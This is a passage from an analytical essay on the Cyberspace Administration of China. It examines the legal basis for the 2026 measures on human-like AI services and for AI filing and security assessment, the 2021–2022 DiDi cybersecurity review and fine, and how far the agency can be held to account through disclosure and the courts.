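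The other case fits Article 13 better. A company in Jiangsu offered access to several AI models through two websites without the required assessment, and the authorities ordered a correction and gave it a warning. Neither AI case led to a fine, whereas four of the five cases in which the CAC named the Cybersecurity Law did.

Han Kun's survey does not specify whether the labelling measures are a departmental rule or a normative document. If they are a normative document, Article 16 bars them from creating any penalty. The basic duty to label has a firmer legal basis, because the rules on synthetic media also impose it and the 2023 generative AI measures require providers to follow it. The classification matters more for details that the labelling measures add, such as the requirement to put the provider's name or code in a file's metadata.

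### Tracing three duties to higher law

A rule that sets a lawful fine may still impose a duty that has no legal basis. The legal basis for duties in the 2026 measures varies, as three of them show.

Article 21 of the measures requires providers to have a convenient channel for complaints, set time limits for replies, and report the outcome. Article 51 of the Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to set up a complaints system for information security, publicise it and handle complaints promptly. For complaints about information security, then, the measures mostly add procedural detail, which is the purpose of a departmental rule. Whether the CAC may punish a breach is less certain, because the Cybersecurity Law's chapter on liability sets no penalty for failing to provide a complaints system. A strict reading of Article 13 would prevent the CAC from adding one.

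Article 14 forbids providers to offer minors virtual relatives or virtual partners. The draft would have allowed emotional companionship with a guardian's consent. A commentary carried by Huanqiu, *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务* (2026), defended the ban by arguing that many apps' modes for minors were a formality that young users could easily avoid. That argument supports the ban as policy but does not supply legal authority for it.

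The legal authority has to come mainly from the State Council's regulations on protecting minors online. Article 14 of the Cybersecurity Law also commits the state to punishing the use of networks to harm minors' physical or mental health. These provisions make protecting minors online a proper subject for a CAC rule. Whether they support a complete ban on one type of product depends on how specific a higher-level provision has to be to authorize one.

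The duty in Article 13 to intervene in a crisis is harder to trace to a statute. If an adult user clearly shows an intention to commit suicide, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must offer help and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law requires emergency plans only for cybersecurity incidents such as viruses, attacks and intrusions, which do not include a user in despair.

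Article 44 of the same law is even an obstacle, since it generally forbids operators to give personal information to others without consent. The measures partly address this by requiring providers to obtain an emergency contact through their user agreement. Consent can make the disclosure lawful, but it does not explain where the duty to disclose comes from. No provision of the Cybersecurity Law clearly requires disclosure, and the data laws are a more natural basis for rules on handling the information than for a duty to disclose it.

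The fine of up to 200,000 yuan could apply to a failure to intervene, so one of the measures' heaviest sanctions may enforce one of the duties with the weakest legal basis. This is partly because the two limits interact. The CAC can use its own fines only where higher legislation does not punish an act, and that legislation often does not regulate the act either, so it may provide no basis for the duty. A State Council decision or order could supply that basis, but the final measures do not cite one.

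### Filing, security assessment and licensing

A licence is official permission without which an activity is unlawful. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, a departmental rule may fill in the details of a licence that higher legislation has created, but may not create one. The 2023 generative AI measures are consistent with this, because Article 23 creates no licence and requires providers to obtain one only where laws or administrative regulations already do.

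On paper, however, algorithm filing gives the authorities information but no power to decide whether a service may exist, because the algorithm rules let them refuse a filing only if the papers are incomplete. Filing applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning roughly that they can influence public debate or organise people. The provider must file within ten working days after the service starts. If the papers are complete, the CAC or its provincial office must accept them within 30 working days and issue a number.

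A security assessment is more demanding. The April 2023 draft would have required every provider of generative AI to submit one to the CAC before offering a service to the public. The final measures limited the duty to services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Under the 2026 measures, providers of human-like services must carry out an assessment and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office when they launch a service, add functions, or reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The office reviews reports every year and can order a new assessment, but the measures do not require its approval before launch.

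In practice, the difference is smaller. Han Kun advises that generative AI services with influence over opinion must separately file or register the service itself, although Article 17 of the 2023 measures mentions only the security assessment and algorithm filing. *中央网信办专项行动* (2026), an official account of a CAC campaign that began in April 2026, lists failure to file or register large models among the main targets. The campaign's first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products for various violations. Huawei added a check on generative AI filing to its app store. The 2026 measures require app stores to check the filing and assessment status of human-like services and to act against apps that break the rules.

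An unfiled service can therefore lose its main way of reaching users, even though no rule calls the filing a licence. If officials refuse to file a model only because documents are missing, the procedure remains a form of notification. But if they refuse because they judge the model unsafe, and the provider may not operate without the filing, the procedure works as a licence and needs a basis in higher legislation.

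## How the CAC's role has grown and who can hold it to account

On 2 July 2021 the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi raised US$4.4 billion by listing in New York. It stopped DiDi from registering new users during the review and soon ordered app stores to remove its apps. On 10 July the CAC published draft rules extending such reviews to foreign listings. On 21 July 2022 it fined DiDi 8.026 billion yuan, about US$1.2 billion, and fined the company's chief executive and president 1 million yuan each.

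This was the CAC's first cybersecurity review, and it tested the agency's powers to make rules, supervise and punish in a single case. The fine was about 40,000 times the largest that a departmental rule can normally set, so the CAC needed a statute to authorize it.

### The legal basis for the DiDi case

The CAC gave different legal grounds for its review of DiDi and for the fine. DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022) translates the announcement and an interview with an unnamed CAC official. The agency opened the review under the National Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law, using its existing review measures. It based the fine on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Administrative Penalty Law.

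The official listed 16 violations, which included collecting almost 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums, gathering 107 million items of facial recognition data and storing 57.8 million drivers' identity numbers in plain text. The review had also found data handling that seriously affected national security, but the CAC would not publish the details. Neither the announcement nor the interview mentions the New York listing, although DiDi had reportedly gone ahead with it after the authorities asked for a delay.

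The decision to open the review is the hardest step to justify, because the rules in force in July 2021 covered purchases of products and services, and a share sale is not such a purchase. The earlier measures already let the CAC start a review on its own initiative, as Han Kun explains in a note on the revised version, so it could open one even if DiDi had no duty to apply. But that power does not establish that a share sale, or the data a company holds, was a proper subject for a review.

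The ban on new users raises a similar problem, because the CAC imposed it seven months before a rule that could support it took effect on 15 February 2022. That rule, Article 16 in DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Review Measures (Revised)* (2022), requires a company under review to take steps to prevent and reduce risks.

Mingli Shi raised different objections to the fine in DigiChina's *Unpacking the DiDi Decision* (2022), a forum of specialists. Shi argued that the CAC had presented the matter as a cybersecurity case but decided it mainly on privacy. Shi inferred that the CAC had used the Personal Information Protection Law because it allows fines of up to 5% of annual turnover, far above the limits in the other two laws. On Shi's reading, the privacy law authorises the CAC only to coordinate and leaves enforcement to State Council departments, yet the CAC alone signed the decision.

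Shi's argument depends on whether the CAC may supervise companies itself, which the coordination clause of the Cybersecurity Law (Article 8 in the 2016 text, now Article 9) also leaves in doubt. Horsley reads the privacy law as giving the CAC powers of supervision too. In an interview with Kuo, *In a League of Its Own* (2023), the China scholar Rogier Creemers similarly describes the CAC as responsible for protecting personal information under that law. Shi's reading is possible, but it is not strong enough on its own to show that the fine was unlawful.

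Shi also objected that the CAC had applied the laws retroactively. The CAC's official said that the violations had begun in June 2015 and were continuing. The privacy law took effect in November 2021, so the CAC could apply it to DiDi's conduct after that. Outsiders cannot tell whether the fine also covers conduct from the previous six years, because the CAC did not publish its full decision or explain how it calculated the fine. In the same DigiChina forum, Horsley contrasted this with the detailed decision that the market regulator published on its fine against Alibaba.

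### Who issued the revised review measures

Decree No. 8, which issued the final version of the revised measures, carries the names of 13 bodies and their heads in DigiChina's translation. The CAC passed the text at one of its own meetings on 16 November 2021, and the other 12 bodies agreed to it. This contradicts Horsley's account that the CAC approved the final version alone, as it had issued the draft, although the Cybersecurity Law required it to act with other regulators. The only body added since the 2020 version was the China Securities Regulatory Commission, which regulates share listings and so had an obvious interest in the new rule.

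Accounts of the draft differ, since Han Kun attributes it to 13 ministries as well. Horsley's criticism is stronger if it is about who shaped the text. In *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China’s Cyber Governance*, Brussee (2026) compared 25 CAC drafts with their final versions and found that documents with more issuing bodies tended to change more. The review measures were the exception, as they had 13 issuers but changed very little. The signatures show that the other agencies accepted the measures, but they are weak evidence that those agencies influenced the text after the draft came out.

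The CAC has a better legal basis for reviewing listings under the revised measures than it had in July 2021. The measures cite the Data Security Law, which took effect in September 2021, and their Article 7 expressly requires platforms holding the personal information of more than 1 million users to apply for review before listing abroad.

They also give the Party a formal role in decisions. The CAC's review office needs approval from the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission to open a review that a participating agency has proposed, or to reach a conclusion when the agencies disagree about the outcome. In these cases, a Party commission has the final say, although the company deals with a state office. A company that thinks the reviewers are biased can complain to the review office itself or to a "relevant department".

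### Horsley's accountability argument

The review process illustrates Horsley's wider argument that the CAC uses the powers of a state agency without accepting all the duties of one. Horsley recognises that the CAC follows much of the ordinary procedure. It consults on draft rules and publishes the requirements for online news licences, and its earlier enforcement rules for online content allow hearings, administrative appeals and lawsuits over penalties.

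The CAC discloses much less about itself. When Horsley wrote in August 2022, it had not published the document that normally sets out an agency's duties, structure and staffing. It also did not publish its budget and accounts, or the annual report on open government information that State Council regulations require of administrative agencies. Its website offered no way to request information. After the CAC apparently finished reviewing two other companies, the only public information came from the companies, which said in short statements that they had corrected unspecified security problems.

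It was also unclear how anyone could challenge the agency. A company can normally contest an official decision in court or through administrative reconsideration, a statutory appeal within the administration. The CAC's website offered only a way to report breaches of Party discipline and a mailbox for writing to the director. Under the CAC's measures on data exports, a company that disagrees with a security assessment can ask for a reassessment, but the second result is final.

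Horsley links these gaps to the CAC's status as a merged Party-state body. The Supreme People's Court held in 2018 that information produced by Party organisations is generally exempt from the disclosure rules. But after that year's restructuring, the State Council told the Party's propaganda department that merged bodies should in principle count as administrative organs when they independently perform statutory functions in their own names. On that principle, the CAC should disclose information about its regulatory work just as a ministry would.

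Some merged bodies, including the National Administration of State Secrets Protection, publish annual reports on open information, so Party status alone is a poor explanation for the CAC's failure to do so. The lack of reports makes it harder for outsiders to find out who made a decision and on what authority, but it does not make any particular fine or rule unlawful.

### What has changed since 2022

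In September 2022 the CAC published draft rules on enforcement procedure, which Horsley translated for DigiChina as *Provisions on Procedures for Administrative Law Enforcement by Cyberspace Departments* (2022). Horsley had complained that the existing rules predated the 2021 overhaul of the Administrative Penalty Law and might not apply beyond online content. The draft also covered cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

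It required at least two qualified officers for each investigation and barred illegally obtained evidence. Companies could ask an officer with a conflict of interest to withdraw, and had a right to request a hearing before certain penalties. If one act broke several provisions, the authorities could fine the company only once, under the provision with the heaviest fine.

The CAC issued the final rules in 2023. Brussee found that documents on the CAC's own administration were among those that changed least between draft and final version, so the draft is probably a fair guide to the final rules. The rules partly address Horsley's criticism of enforcement. But the draft relied on higher-level cyberspace offices to supervise lower-level ones, which provides no supervision of the CAC itself, at the top. Rules on penalties also don't make the CAC's budget, structure or relationship with the Party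 commission any clearer.

The 2023 amendment to the Legislation Law placed the CAC's rules in a more secure legal category, and the 2024 regulations strengthened the Ministry of Justice's review of them. Both changes improve supervision of the CAC's rules more than supervision of its decisions in individual cases such as DiDi's.

### Whether anyone can sue

Horsley found no lawsuit against the CAC at the central level, and the two local cases in the study give conflicting signs of whether local offices can be sued. In 2019, a Harbin court held that the city's internet information office was not an administrative organ that could be sued. In Shanghai, the municipal office was the defendant in a 2020 appeal over its reply to a request for information, and it apparently did not dispute that it could be a defendant. The court dismissed the action because the information was not subject to disclosure.

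Two local cases cannot settle whether the CAC itself can be sued. The Harbin ruling is more direct because the court addressed the office's legal status, but it comes from a court of first instance. The Shanghai case shows only that a lawsuit could proceed when the office raised no objection. Neither lawsuit challenged a fine or a departmental rule.

The cases still matter to companies because the CAC leaves most enforcement to its local counterparts, according to Creemers in the interview with Kuo. So a company is more likely to want to sue a city or provincial office than the CAC in Beijing. The local offices vary widely in ability. *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?*, by Zhang, Xu and Liu, describes a county office in east China that lacked the technology and power to do its job.

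Wider searches of court records also turn up few challenges to regulators. For *Authoritarian Privacy* (2024), Jia searched the national database of judgments in August 2023 for the Personal Information Protection Law and found 165 entries. Of these, 83 were criminal, 50 were civil and only one was administrative, the category that includes lawsuits against government bodies. Jia warns that the sample is unrepresentative. The database is also incomplete. *An Alternate Vision* (2021), a study of cases citing the Cybersecurity Law, reports that several of its cases had disappeared from the official website. The count suggests that few people use the privacy law against regulators, but it doesn't prove that nobody has sued a cyberspace office.

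Jia's account of why China adopted privacy laws may help explain this. Jia argues that the leadership uses these laws to gain legitimacy by protecting citizens from criminals, companies and careless local governments, while leaving the central authorities' own surveillance largely untouched. The CAC has provided some of this protection. In January 2018, for example, it rebuked the payments company Ant for automatically enrolling users in its private credit-scoring scheme.

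State prosecutors have also used privacy law against local agencies. In Jiangxi, they got a county agricultural bureau to take more than a thousand farmers' bank details and identity numbers off the internet. Such cases give citizens some protection against officials, but the ones Jia describes involve local bodies, and prosecutors choose which cases to pursue. A government that wants credit for protecting privacy has good reason to publicise enforcement, but much less reason to let companies sue the central regulator.

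### Party rank and the other ministries

The CAC's Party status makes it hard to hold to account, but may also make it better at its statutory job of coordination. Ma (2024), in *“Informal Regulation” of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building*, argues that central Party bodies have the same formal rank as ministries but more prestige, because they report directly to the Party leadership. Ma concludes that the CAC can secure ministries' cooperation more easily than the State Council Information Office, its predecessor as the main regulator of online content.

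Creemers likewise told Kuo that Party identity gives the agency more political weight than a ministry. The two accounts are not independent, because Ma cites earlier work by Creemers for the comparison with the Information Office. Creemers also describes a dispute that this weight did not settle. The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security fought over data protection for years, so few regulations emerged, and the legislature passed the two data laws partly to clarify each agency's responsibilities.

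Brussee's figures also suggest that other agencies can restrain the CAC. Brussee measured how many distinct words each draft shared with its final version, on a scale from 0 to 1. Brussee expected the CAC to have strong preferences on some subjects, such as censorship, and weak preferences on others, such as consumer protection. The median score was 0.78 for the first group and 0.53 for the second. The link between the scores and the number of issuing bodies was modest, but it became stronger when Brussee removed the review measures as an outlier. Public controversy over a subject made no clear difference to the scores.

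Brussee had only 25 pairs of documents and does not claim to have found the cause. Ministries may also have negotiated changes in private while the public was commenting. But the pattern fits the law, under which the CAC needs partners when a subject extends beyond its own field. Brussee notes that where the division of work is unclear, the CAC can still write rules that in effect widen its authority. The CAC may do this in practice, but Article 91 of the Legislation Law forbids it without a basis in higher law.

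The 2023 rules on generative AI are the clearest case of the CAC giving way. The draft made providers responsible for all the content their systems generated. Chinese experts published criticisms and sent them to the CAC, recommending a softer approach to protect technological development. Sixty-four days after the comment period closed, the CAC and its co-signers issued a final version that exempted research and services not offered to the public. It also required providers to take adequate measures against prohibited content instead of holding them responsible for every output.

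Brussee attributes the change largely to competition with the United States and disagreement within the government over how to balance security and development. According to Brussee, the experts objected to the duties' effect on the industry, not to the CAC's legal authority to impose them.
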